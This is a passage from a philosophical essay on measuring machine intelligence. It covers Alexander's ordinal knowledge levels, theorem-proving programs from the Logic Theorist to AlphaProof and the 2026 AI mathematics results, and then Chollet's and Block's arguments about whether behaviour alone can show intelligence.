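In the formal version, the number n stands for the nth program in a fixed list of all programs that print numbers, and n is a code if program n prints only codes. The agents' language has a name for every number and symbols for "program y prints x", "x is a code" and "agent i knows that". Alexander left out symbols for addition and multiplication to show that his results don't depend on the self-referential sentences that Kurt Gödel built out of arithmetic.

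Writing |n| for the ordinal that n codes, he defines an agent's level as follows:

*the least ordinal greater than |n| for every number n that the agent knows to be a code.*

An agent that knows codes for only 0, 1 and 2 has level 3. An agent that knows a code for each finite number, but none for ω or above, has level ω. An agent that knows no codes has level 0, whatever else it knows. Gaps don't affect the level, so an agent whose only known code is for ω² has level ω² + 1.

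Every agent has a level, and some program codes it. We can build that program by taking one that lists everything the agent knows and changing it to print just n whenever it reaches a statement of the form "n is a code". Since the agent knows only truths, the new program prints only codes, so it is itself a code. Its ordinal is the least one above all the ordinals whose codes the agent knows, which is the agent's level. The agent can't know that this program is a code, because the agent's level would then have to be greater than itself.

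The agent doesn't need to understand any of this. Alexander points out that the definition works even if the agent's makers have told it only that a certain set of numbers exists, and not what the set is for. An agent at a higher level also doesn't necessarily know everything that an agent at a lower level knows.

### When one agent vouches for another

Alexander says that agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows that B is truthful, meaning that whatever B knows is true, and A also knows B's code, meaning its program. Strictly, the second condition is a little weaker, requiring only that for any property the language can express, A knows a program that lists exactly the numbers B knows to have that property.

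He also assumes that the agents have a "rudimentary knowledge of ordinals", which is just the rule that a program printing only codes is itself a code. Under that assumption, his Theorem 1 is that if A totally endorses B, A has a higher level than B. The proof takes six steps:

1. Since A knows B's program, A knows of some program, number n on the list, that it prints exactly the numbers B knows to be codes.
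2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that every number B knows to be a code really is one.
3. By logic, A knows that program n prints nothing but codes.
4. A knows the rule that a program printing only codes is a code, so A knows that n is a code.
5. What A knows is true, so program n really does print exactly the codes B knows. The ordinal of n is the least one above all of theirs, which by definition is B's level.
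6. A's level is greater than the ordinal of every code A knows, including n. So A's level is greater than B's.

For example, suppose B knows codes for all the finite numbers and for nothing higher. B's level is ω, and n codes ω. A knows that n is a code, so A's level is at least ω + 1.

A never has to run B's program. In the 2020 paper, Alexander describes how A could write a general program that simulates an agent that wakes in an empty room with orders to list codes, then paste B's program into it as text and reason about the combined program. A slow agent can therefore have a higher level than a much faster one. The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, since A can have a higher level than B without knowing anything about B's program or truthfulness.

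So no infinite series of such agents can exist in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would decrease forever, which ordinals can't do. This corollary doesn't mention levels, so it holds even if ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence. It also implies that no agent with the rudimentary knowledge totally endorses itself. William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that a mechanical agent can't know both its own program and that everything it knows is true. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) shows that such an agent can know its own program, by constructing one that does. Alexander uses these results to argue that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, is not inevitable, although he acknowledges that the argument might not apply if the designers hide parts of the code from each other.

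Logicians have found a similar pattern in mathematical theories, meaning sets of axioms together with everything that follows from them. It was already known that there are endless descending chains of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) shows that a chain must end if each theory proves that all the next one's theorems in a class called Π¹₁ (pronounced "pi-one-one") are true. This class includes claims that a given ordering has no endless descent. The result applies to theories that have a certain minimum of axioms and whose own Π¹₁ theorems are true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) shows that under a weaker requirement, where each theory proves the next one right only about claims that some number passes a finite check, a computer program can generate a chain that descends forever.

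Whether a chain of endorsements can be endless depends on how much each member vouches for. Alexander's agents vouch for everything the next agent knows, including its claims about codes. He notes in a footnote to the 2020 paper that the known endless chains exist only for weaker languages than the one his agents use.

### Turning a real agent into a list of theorems

So far the agents are mathematical objects. Alexander connects them to ordinary agents through a two-step thought experiment.

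First, the experimenter orders each agent to do nothing until further notice except utter every fact that it can think of, knows to be true and can express in the formal language. When such a statement mentions what Agent 5 knows, this means whatever Agent 5 would utter if it received the same order and then lost all contact with the outside. Second, the experimenter immediately isolates every agent from all stimulus, for example by cutting its sensory inputs, so no further notice can reach it.

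The order restricts what the agents may utter but not how they may think. In one of his examples, an agent remembers that its maths professor said that ε₀ is an ordinal, and it trusts the professor. It concludes that a certain number n, a standard code for ε₀, is a code. It utters this conclusion without mentioning the professor, because the language has no words for professors. Agent 4 knows that Agent 5 trusts its own professor on this point, so Agent 4 may utter "Agent 5 knows that n is a code". But Agent 4 need not conclude that n is a code if it doesn't trust Agent 5.

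Some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals, so Alexander suggests that the instruction might define them. The result also depends on when the experiment happens, because agents keep learning until it begins.

He expects some agents to misbehave:

- One might immediately utter "1 = 0", out of spite or anger at losing its senses.
- One might become catatonic and utter nothing.
- One might utter things outside the language, such as demands to have its senses back.
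- One might utter A, and utter that A implies B, but never get round to B, through lack of memory or low spirits.
- One might try to behave but trust an agent that doesn't, and so repeat a false claim that some number is a code.

He says little can be said about these agents, and assigns levels only to the well-behaved ones. A silent agent therefore has no level, rather than a low one. This doesn't settle what an observer may conclude from its silence. The last kind of misbehaviour is the hardest to spot, because the agent is sincere and may be wrong about a single number.

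In the 2020 paper, Alexander bases a working definition of knowledge on a similar command. Under this definition, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) knows a fact if and only if it would list that fact when commanded to spend eternity listing all the facts it knows. The circularity seems harmless, because the second "knows" is part of the command. Someone could likewise define a person's favourite colour as the one she would name if asked for her favourite.

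A bigger difficulty is that this makes knowledge a disposition to obey. Suppose a spiteful agent has worked out a code for ε₀ but would print only "1 = 0" when commanded. In the first paper, this agent is misbehaving but presumably knows a lot. Read literally, the later definition implies that it knows only "1 = 0", which is false and so can't be known. Alexander avoids the problem by considering only idealised, truthful agents. A definition for other agents would need a condition like Block's, that the agent has suitable beliefs and desires, and an observer outside the room couldn't check whether the agent met it.

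### What an observer could learn from the printout

Alexander's measure seems behavioural, even though he contrasts measuring what a system does with measuring what an agent knows. In the experiment, he infers an agent's knowledge from its utterances. Two systems that would print the same statements therefore have the same level, however they produce them, and a recording of the printout would presumably have the same level as the original system. His measure differs from earlier ones in needing no inputs, but like them, it doesn't involve looking inside the agent.

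Still, no one could carry out this test, because a finite record of a machine's output can disqualify the machine or set a minimum for its level, but can never determine the level. Suppose a machine has printed a million statements, all true, and the highest ordinal among its codes is ω². If the machine is well-behaved, its level is at least ω² + 1. It may be about to print a code for ε₀, or it may never go any higher, so the record is consistent with arbitrarily high levels. The record is also consistent with the machine having no level, since its next statement could be "1 = 0".

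Even the minimum is hard to establish. The printout might include "4817 is a code" without any indication of which ordinal 4817 codes or any reason to believe the claim. To check it, an observer would need to know that everything program 4817 prints is a code, that everything those programs print is a code, and so on, and that every such chain ends. Running the programs doesn't settle this, because there may be infinitely many chains, with no limit on their length.

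No mechanical method can confirm all the true claims of this kind and none of the false ones. Such a method would yield a program that prints exactly the codes, which is impossible. Even a device that could tell whether any given program ever stops would not be enough.

The observer could try to prove that 4817 is a code, but her own abilities limit what she can prove. Suppose she is a truthful, mechanical agent with level ω². She knows no code for ω² or for anything higher. If the machine's level is higher than hers, it will eventually print a true claim about a code without her knowing that the claim is true. Alexander doesn't draw this consequence, but it follows directly from his definition. She could trust the machine's claim, but the machine's truthfulness is one of the things she is supposed to be checking.

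Theorem 1 offers another way to judge the machine's intelligence. An observer who has the rudimentary knowledge, knows the machine's program, and knows that the machine is truthful can rank it as less intelligent than herself without reading any of the printout. But this method relies on her knowledge of the program, so it no longer tests the machine by its behaviour.

The machine may still have a level, just as every object has an exact Kolmogorov complexity even though nobody can calculate it for every object. The level could be what a machine's intelligence is, but it is of little use for detecting that intelligence.

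The level also ignores speed and order. If one machine prints a code for ε₀ in its first minute and another prints it after a trillion years, the code counts equally for both, though most people would judge the second machine less intelligent. In the 2020 paper, Alexander accepts that a machine could be faster than its designer and better at solving problems in real time, yet have a lower level. He finds the theorem interesting for this reason, because a line of machines could look more and more capable while its mathematical knowledge shrank.

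### High levels from little thought

Alexander's main argument that the level tracks intelligence rests on comparing the ordinals to a ladder. If an agent reaches a rung by using certain facts and techniques, any agent with the same facts and techniques could apply them again and go a little higher. To reach a rung that not every such agent could reach, an agent has to come up with something new, which takes creativity, pattern-matching and the ability to generalise. The ladder has no top, and for each agent there is a rung it can't reach, so there is always room to rank one agent above another.

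He doesn't claim that this is the one true measure of intelligence. He agrees with the AI researcher Pei Wang's criticism that an AGI is much more than a set of known mathematical facts, and he grants that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. He also says "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

Even that name may be too broad. Alexander compares his measure to the one logicians use for theories, the "proof-theoretic ordinal", which is roughly how far up the ordinals a theory can prove that every descending sequence ends. Two theories can share an ordinal even though one proves more. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) gives the example of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) and the same axioms plus the statement that they never lead to a contradiction. The second theory proves more, but both have the ordinal ε₀.

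Walsh (2022), in *Characterizations of ordinal analysis*, states a much more general result, usually credited to Georg Kreisel. For a wide class of theories, adding a true Σ¹₁ ("sigma-one-one") statement leaves the ordinal unchanged. A Σ¹₁ statement claims that some set of numbers with a certain property exists, and every statement of ordinary arithmetic counts as one. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is true, such a theory could adopt it as an axiom and keep the same ordinal. Walsh also shows that the ranking by ordinal measures something definite, because for a slightly narrower class of theories it matches a ranking by which Π¹₁ statements each theory could prove if it could use every true Σ¹₁ statement.

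These results are about theories, not Alexander's agents, but the two definitions are close enough that his measure probably has a similar limitation. An agent that settled every open problem about prime numbers might score no higher as a result.

A single fact of the right kind, on the other hand, can give an agent an arbitrarily high level. Every level has a code, so for any well-behaved agent, however brilliant, some number n codes its level. A program that stores the one statement "n is a code" and prints that statement and whatever follows from it by logic has a higher level than that agent. Finding the right n may be hard, but the program doesn't have to do it.

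Alexander says that his ladder avoids a known problem with IQ tests, that somebody can design an algorithm that dominates any given test but is otherwise unintelligent. This is true in one sense, because no algorithm can reach every rung. But for each agent, some trivial program still ranks above it.

A program that works by brute force seems less like a trick. Mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics from the standard axioms of set theory. Assume that everything these axioms imply about codes is true. A short program could write out every string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each is a valid proof from the axioms. Checking is mechanical, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Whenever a proof ends in a statement that Alexander's language can express, the program prints the statement, along with whatever follows by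 logic.

This program never chooses a promising line of attack or notices a pattern. It is also hopelessly slow, because with fifty symbols, the number of strings exactly 1,000 symbols long has about 1,700 digits. But speed doesn't count, and the program eventually prints every claim about codes that the axioms can prove. Its level would be an ordinal so large that nobody has yet described it explicitly. A mathematician whose knowledge of codes all followed from the same axioms could not have a higher level. Neither this objection nor the one about the single stored fact comes from Alexander's papers or from a published reply to them.

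The measure gives the high level to the program, although a defender could plausibly say that the intelligence was in the people who found the axioms. The same thing happens in his own example of the professor, where an agent that hears about ε₀ from someone it trusts rises to at least ε₀ + 1, just as if it had worked everything out alone. The ladder argument assumes that an agent can reach a new rung only by inventing something, but an agent can also be told what it needs.

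Alexander has a better defence, which is that his measure is meant only for general systems. In the 2020 paper, he says that the broad AGIs he is discussing should be able, with proper instructions, to attempt any reasonable, well-defined task. The brute-force program can attempt only its one job, so the measure was not meant for it. On this reading, the level ranks agents whose general intelligence nobody disputes. This defence doesn't resolve the case of the professor, since one general agent may still outrank another only because it had a better-informed teacher.

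If the measure applies only to general agents, the observer has to know that the system is one before she uses the measure. In the isolation experiment she has some evidence, because the agent understood a complicated order in ordinary language and carried it out. But that happened while its inputs were still open. Someone who arrives after the door has closed and finds only the printout can't tell whether the machine ever understood an order.

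## Does proving theorems count as intelligence or only as a skill?

Machines that print theorems have existed since the 1950s, and some now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They are better evidence than an imaginary machine because people know at least something about how each one works.

### Two programs and one book

In 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon's program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The book's early theorems concern words such as "not", "or" and "if". One is that if neither p nor q is true, then p is not true.

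The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. To prove B, it searched its axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form "if A, then B", and then tried to prove A. To prove "if A, then C", it might find "if A, then B" and then try to prove "if B, then C". It used rules of thumb to decide what to try, and none of them guaranteed success. The alternative was to generate every possible proof by brute force, which Newell, Shaw and Simon called the British Museum algorithm because it seemed about as sensible as expecting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the museum's books. In the tests they reported in 1957, the program proved 38 of 52 theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took up to five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45.

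The logician Hao Wang described a third way in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). His program followed fixed rules instead of guessing or generating every proof. It wrote a statement's assumptions on the left and its conclusion on the right, then removed the logical words one by one. For the theorem about p and q, the left begins as "not (p or q)" and the right as "not p". Removing a "not" moves what follows it to the other side, which leaves p on the left and "p or q" on the right. Removing the "or" leaves p and q on the right. Since p is now on both sides, the statement is a theorem. Some rules split a problem in two, and then each half must end with a letter on both sides. If the logical words run out and no letter is on both sides, the statement is not a theorem.

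Wang's program proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the book's first five chapters, including all those the Logic Theorist had attempted. The run took about 37 minutes on an IBM 704, all but about three of them spent reading in the problems and printing the proofs. The two programs' times can't be compared fairly because they ran on different computers. Wang still mocked his rivals, remarking that they had taken a butcher's knife to a chicken and failed to kill it.

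Someone shown one of the Logic Theorist's 38 theorems, without its proof, could not tell whether the Logic Theorist or Wang's program had produced it. The programs' proofs look different, and so do their complete lists of theorems, because the Logic Theorist's list has gaps. But most people would probably see more intelligence in the Logic Theorist, because it had to decide what to try. Newell, Shaw and Simon were studying how people solve problems without a sure method, whereas Wang wanted the theorems. He used a method, developed from earlier work in logic, that produced them without the need for good judgement.

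Proving a theorem is evidence of judgement only if no easy method would have proved it. Wang's method covers a small part of logic. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of logic, whether it has a proof. Brute force can still find the proofs that exist, but far too slowly for most interesting theorems. If a machine proves a hard theorem within days, something must have guided its search. We can't tell from the theorem whether the machine worked out that guidance or its designers supplied it.

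### Search with a checker

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, takes a statement written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and tries to produce a proof in the same language. At each point a neural network suggests possible next moves, such as arguing by induction. Lean carries out each move and returns either an error or the goals that remain to be proved. The network also estimates how promising each position is, so the search can concentrate on the better ones. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and Lean has checked every step.

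Lean then confirms that every step follows by the rules. It does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, or whether the theorem is new or important.

According to DeepMind's 2025 paper in *Nature*, AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, which another program had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. For the hardest problems, it also trained on variations of each one. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and a companion system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours.

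Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) had reported that its Lean prover solved two problems adapted from the Olympiad. A year after AlphaProof's result, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model worked within contest hours, with no internet, code or formal checker. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists marked them. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose and not trained specifically for the Olympiad. Specialised provers have also kept improving. On Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, a system called Axiom Prover led in early September 2026 with 264 solved.

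When a checker such as Lean tests a prover's output, the prover can make many bad guesses without harming its record. Lean rejects them, and an observer sees only the proofs that pass. A flawless record is therefore little evidence of whether the prover can recognise its own mistakes. A system writing unchecked prose has to catch its own mistakes, so the errors it leaves in are also evidence of how well it does so.

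### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts from a model that it had neither released nor named. Outsiders could not question the model and knew it largely through its mathematics. OpenAI also provided some notes, including estimates of the computing power used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results.

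The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each with a main result and perhaps some consequences or alternative proofs. Roughly 42 per cent of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the figure at 127 of 372 problems, or 34 per cent. The two counts may use different units, or OpenAI may have added proofs between the two reports, as it had said it would. By either count, more than half of the results lacked a machine-checked proof.

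OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the proofs that Lean had not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

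The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Under this conjecture, all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the real part equals 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker statement, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that no zeros have a real part beyond a fixed boundary less than 1. One manuscript put the boundary at 7/8 and another at 11/12. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, believed the 11/12 paper was correct but was still reviewing it with others in late October. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof by then.

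Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which he released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The full hypothesis implies the weaker one, so OpenAI's conclusion is true if Alpöge's proof holds, though this wouldn't show that OpenAI's argument for it works.

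An observer needs to check the statement of a theorem as well as its proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with Lean code. Both appear to come from the same model. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the written paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. An observer could therefore be right that the system had proved the theorem but wrong about how. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim that its model has proved that a theory underlying particle physics exists mathematically, because the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it.

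### Who chose the problems

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, which isn't a success rate because the 372 may exclude correct but minor results and may include unchecked results that are wrong.

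People seem to have intervened much less once the model started work. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line of the prompt telling the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open". The average result used about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's best public reasoning service. The work on the Riemann hypothesis did not follow the standard procedure, and people edited its write-up for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The work also drew on techniques that Dunn and other mathematicians had developed, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof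 of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*.

In a much smaller exercise in February, called First Proof, outside experts set ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives an earlier internal model's attempts at all ten. After experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct, but it no longer believed one that it had been confident about. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* adds that staff sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but five out of ten on problems somebody else chose is easier to interpret than 372 out of an unknown number of successes.

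The October results are still strong evidence that the model is very good at mathematics. Selection can make a system's average look better than it is, but it can't produce a correct proof of a hard open problem. The manuscripts also show some ability besides proving that Lean output alone would not have shown, because most of the exposition is the model's own and includes citations. The exposition varies a lot in quality. One mathematician quoted by Infobae dismissed some of the texts as "AI slop", and another found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

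### Rational, knowing or skilled

Are such systems intelligent if they can only do mathematics? OpenAI's model may well have other abilities, so a clearer case is AlphaProof, or an imaginary successor that can prove everything the October model can but do nothing else.

Coelho Mollo makes generality one of his four marks of intelligence, and he denies that Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at chess and Go, are intelligent. He allows that their choice of winning moves is rational if one accepts "pointillist rationality", which is rationality confined to one narrow domain. On this view, a system that only proves theorems could be highly rational about proofs without being intelligent.

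But Coelho Mollo treats generality as a matter of degree. He accepts that intelligent behaviour can be moderately general within "limited, albeit broad" domains, such as finding one's way about and dealing with others socially. Wang's program is clearly too narrow to qualify. A prover that can work in geometry, probability and number theory might qualify, if those count as different tasks and not as one task with different vocabulary. Coelho Mollo gives no rule for counting tasks, so we can't tell from his account whether such a prover is intelligent.

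Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, treats intelligence as relative to a domain. A system knows a domain if a mechanism of fixed size keeps giving correct, independent answers as the domain grows without limit. The domain of chess grows with the board, so a program with fixed rules that played correctly on ever larger boards would know chess, even if it could do nothing else. The definition applies less clearly to an engine built only for the ordinary board.

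By this criterion, Wang's program appears to know its part of logic, since the same few rules handle statements of any length. The Logic Theorist has a weaker claim, because it can fail on quite short statements. Anyone who thinks intelligence lies in deciding what to try would rank the two programs the other way round. A brute-force program also seems to pass, because it is short and fixed and eventually finds every proof. Choi's measure counts a program's length but not the time or memory it uses while running. "Knowing", in this sense, therefore distinguishes working an answer out from having it on a list, but doesn't distinguish a good method of working it out from a hopelessly inefficient one.

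In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill, because a developer can give a system skill at almost any task through enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Two pupils may do equally well in a final examination, but if one needed ten lessons and the other ten thousand, the first is the better learner.

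Wang's program acquires no skills, so it scores zero on this view, however many theorems it proves. AlphaProof does learn, but it needed tens of millions of practice statements to reach a standard that talented teenagers reach after perhaps a few thousand, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the teenagers also start with what evolution and years of ordinary life have given them. Outsiders can't apply Chollet's measure to the October model because they don't know how much training went into it, only roughly how much computing went into each answer.

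A theorem printed in an empty room doesn't show how much the machine had learned beforehand. Two machines might print the same proof, one having learned from a single textbook and the other from every paper ever published. The theorem's difficulty helps a little, because nobody can practise on the published solution to an open problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But Alpöge describes his and Claude's argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, so an observer would still have to work out how much of it was new.

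If the machine has an input, Chollet's distinction suggests a practical test. The tester could invent a strange set of axioms that no one has studied, give them to the machine, and record how much its proofs improve over the first hundred problems. This would measure learning within mathematics, but not whether the machine could learn something unrelated, such as cooking.

### How narrow is mathematics?

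Mathematical statements can describe other domains directly, whereas chess moves can do so only if people agree on a code. "White can force a win from this position" is a mathematical claim, so a good enough prover could play chess by proving which moves win. The claims that a circuit never gives a wrong output and that a timetable has no clashes are also mathematical. By 1970 mathematicians had shown that asking whether a given computer program ever stops is equivalent to asking whether a corresponding equation has whole-number solutions. A prover with an input line could therefore help with a wide range of work while printing only theorems and proofs.

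Somebody has to translate a problem into formal terms before a theorem prover can start, and that can be most of the work. Suppose a couple want to seat 120 guests at 15 tables. To write down who must sit with whom, they need to know that two cousins stopped speaking after a funeral, and to guess that one of them will mind more than the other. Finding a plan that meets the conditions is then mathematics. A machine that handles only the finished list has shown no understanding of the family. Similarly, AlphaProof's Olympiad result in 2024 doesn't show that it could read the questions, because people had translated them into the formal language Lean.

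Proving theorems is a narrow task, because the system always derives conclusions from assumptions by valid steps, but the theorems can represent problems from many subjects. How much of this breadth to credit to the system depends on whether it or someone else translates the problems into mathematics. If the system takes no input, the breadth hardly helps the observer, who can't ask about a circuit or a timetable and sees only the theorems the system happens to produce.

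Commentators differ on how strongly mathematical success indicates ability at other tasks. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. These views are compatible, because nobody can run a checker on a wedding plan, so weddings may lie outside the tasks Yudkowsky has in mind. Both are predictions about training methods, and the theorems alone don't confirm either.

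### Choosing what to prove

Proving theorems can be easier for a machine than judging which ones are worth keeping, as Wang found with a second program. It generated its own statements in propositional logic, tested them and kept the theorems that it did not class as trivial. In an hour it formed about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems. Wang was disappointed, because his rules for recognising triviality were too crude and let through far too many dull theorems.

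Proving a theorem takes some of the same judgment as choosing one worth proving. A long proof goes through many intermediate results, and a prover that picks useless ones gets nowhere, so the October model must be able to judge which statements help it reach a given goal. Judging which goals are worth pursuing is different because it depends on what other mathematicians are trying to understand. A result can matter because it explains something or opens up a subject, even if nobody needs it for a proof. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, complained in an open letter that AI companies were treating open problems as benchmarks. They feared that this would close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter, Hindustan Times reports.

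In the October release, OpenAI posed the problems and decided which results to show, so the manuscripts seem to be evidence only of the ability to prove theorems. But several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these itself, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If they are right, the model can also pose problems that surprise experts, which would be considerably more interesting than more proofs. To judge that ability, it would help to know how many uninteresting problems the model also posed.

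In his account of the Riemann proof, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and suggested a crucial step that he thinks will astonish other mathematicians. Choosing the approach required taste, whereas the problem was an obvious choice because number theorists had wanted this theorem for more than 150 years. Most of the early credit for the approach seems to go to Alpöge, at least by his own account.

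Alexander's theorem-uttering agent can't show taste of either kind through its choice of theorems. It has to utter every theorem it can, so the presence of one in its output doesn't show that the agent thinks it worth proving. The agent could still show a preference through the order of its output. If deep results came before endless variations on "p or not p", an observer would have some reason to think that the machine, or whoever programmed it, could tell deep theorems from trivial ones.

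## Could a system with no intelligence give the same outputs?

The best-known argument that no pattern of behaviour guarantees intelligence uses Block's machine, now often nicknamed "Blockhead", which reads its replies from a stored list. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy briefly raised the same worry about the Turing test in 1956, and Block gave it its first thorough treatment in 1981. Even Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who defends the test, wrote in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that the best argument against it is that a machine may just have memorised its behaviour.

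### A machine that looks up its replies

Block argues that because people can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. He supposes that a team of programmers lists them all and keeps every one in which the second speaker talks sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how one particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha if her nephew sat her at a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions.

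The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. They carry on like this until the hour is up.

In a second version, the programmers store a tree. They write one reply to each remark the judge might open with, then one reply to each remark the judge might make next, and so on. The tree takes far less storage because conversations that begin the same way share a branch.

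Either version replies sensibly to anything the judge says, so it has the capacity that Block's behaviourist identifies with intelligence. Block says it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only matches text, and the programmers supplied all the good sense in its replies. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

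Psychologism doesn't require every intelligent being to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently. He thinks denying that they are intelligent would be crude chauvinism. His view rules out at least one way of producing sensible replies, without saying which ways are acceptable. He admits he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs.

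One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what a thing does. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once. Jones plays black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop calling him a genius, so the ordinary use of the word already takes into account how somebody produces a performance. But a behaviourist can explain this case without looking inside Jones, because he could not keep playing well if one grandmaster left, whereas nothing the judge could type would expose Block's machine within its hour.

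In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, by contrast, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, explains why it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the machine's behaviour must differ somehow from an intelligent speaker's. Block stipulates that the typed replies are just as sensible, so the difference would presumably have to lie outside the exchange of text.

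### Replaying a good run

Block's machine needs a stored response to anything the judge might say. A machine needs far fewer stored responses to cheat on a test that never varies. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves a version of this for agents that earn rewards. In his model, an agent's actions so far completely determine the next reward and observation in a deterministic environment. The agents are also deterministic.

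His Lemma 2 is that for any agent A and any single deterministic environment, there is an agent B that ignores all its inputs and earns exactly the same total reward. The proof is short:

1. Put A in the environment and write down its actions in order.
2. Let B be the agent that takes those same actions in that order, whatever it observes and whatever rewards it gets.
3. Put B in the same environment from the start. The opening reward and observation come before any action, so B gets the same ones as A did.
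4. B takes A's first action. The next reward and observation depend only on the actions so far, which are the same, so B again gets what A got.
5. The same reasoning applies at every later step. B's rewards match A's one by one, and so do the totals.

Suppose a mouse explores a maze, backtracks a few times and finds the cheese after forty turns. A clockwork mouse that makes the same forty turns will also reach the cheese. If somebody moves one wall, the real mouse will probably find another way round, but the clockwork one may walk into the wall.

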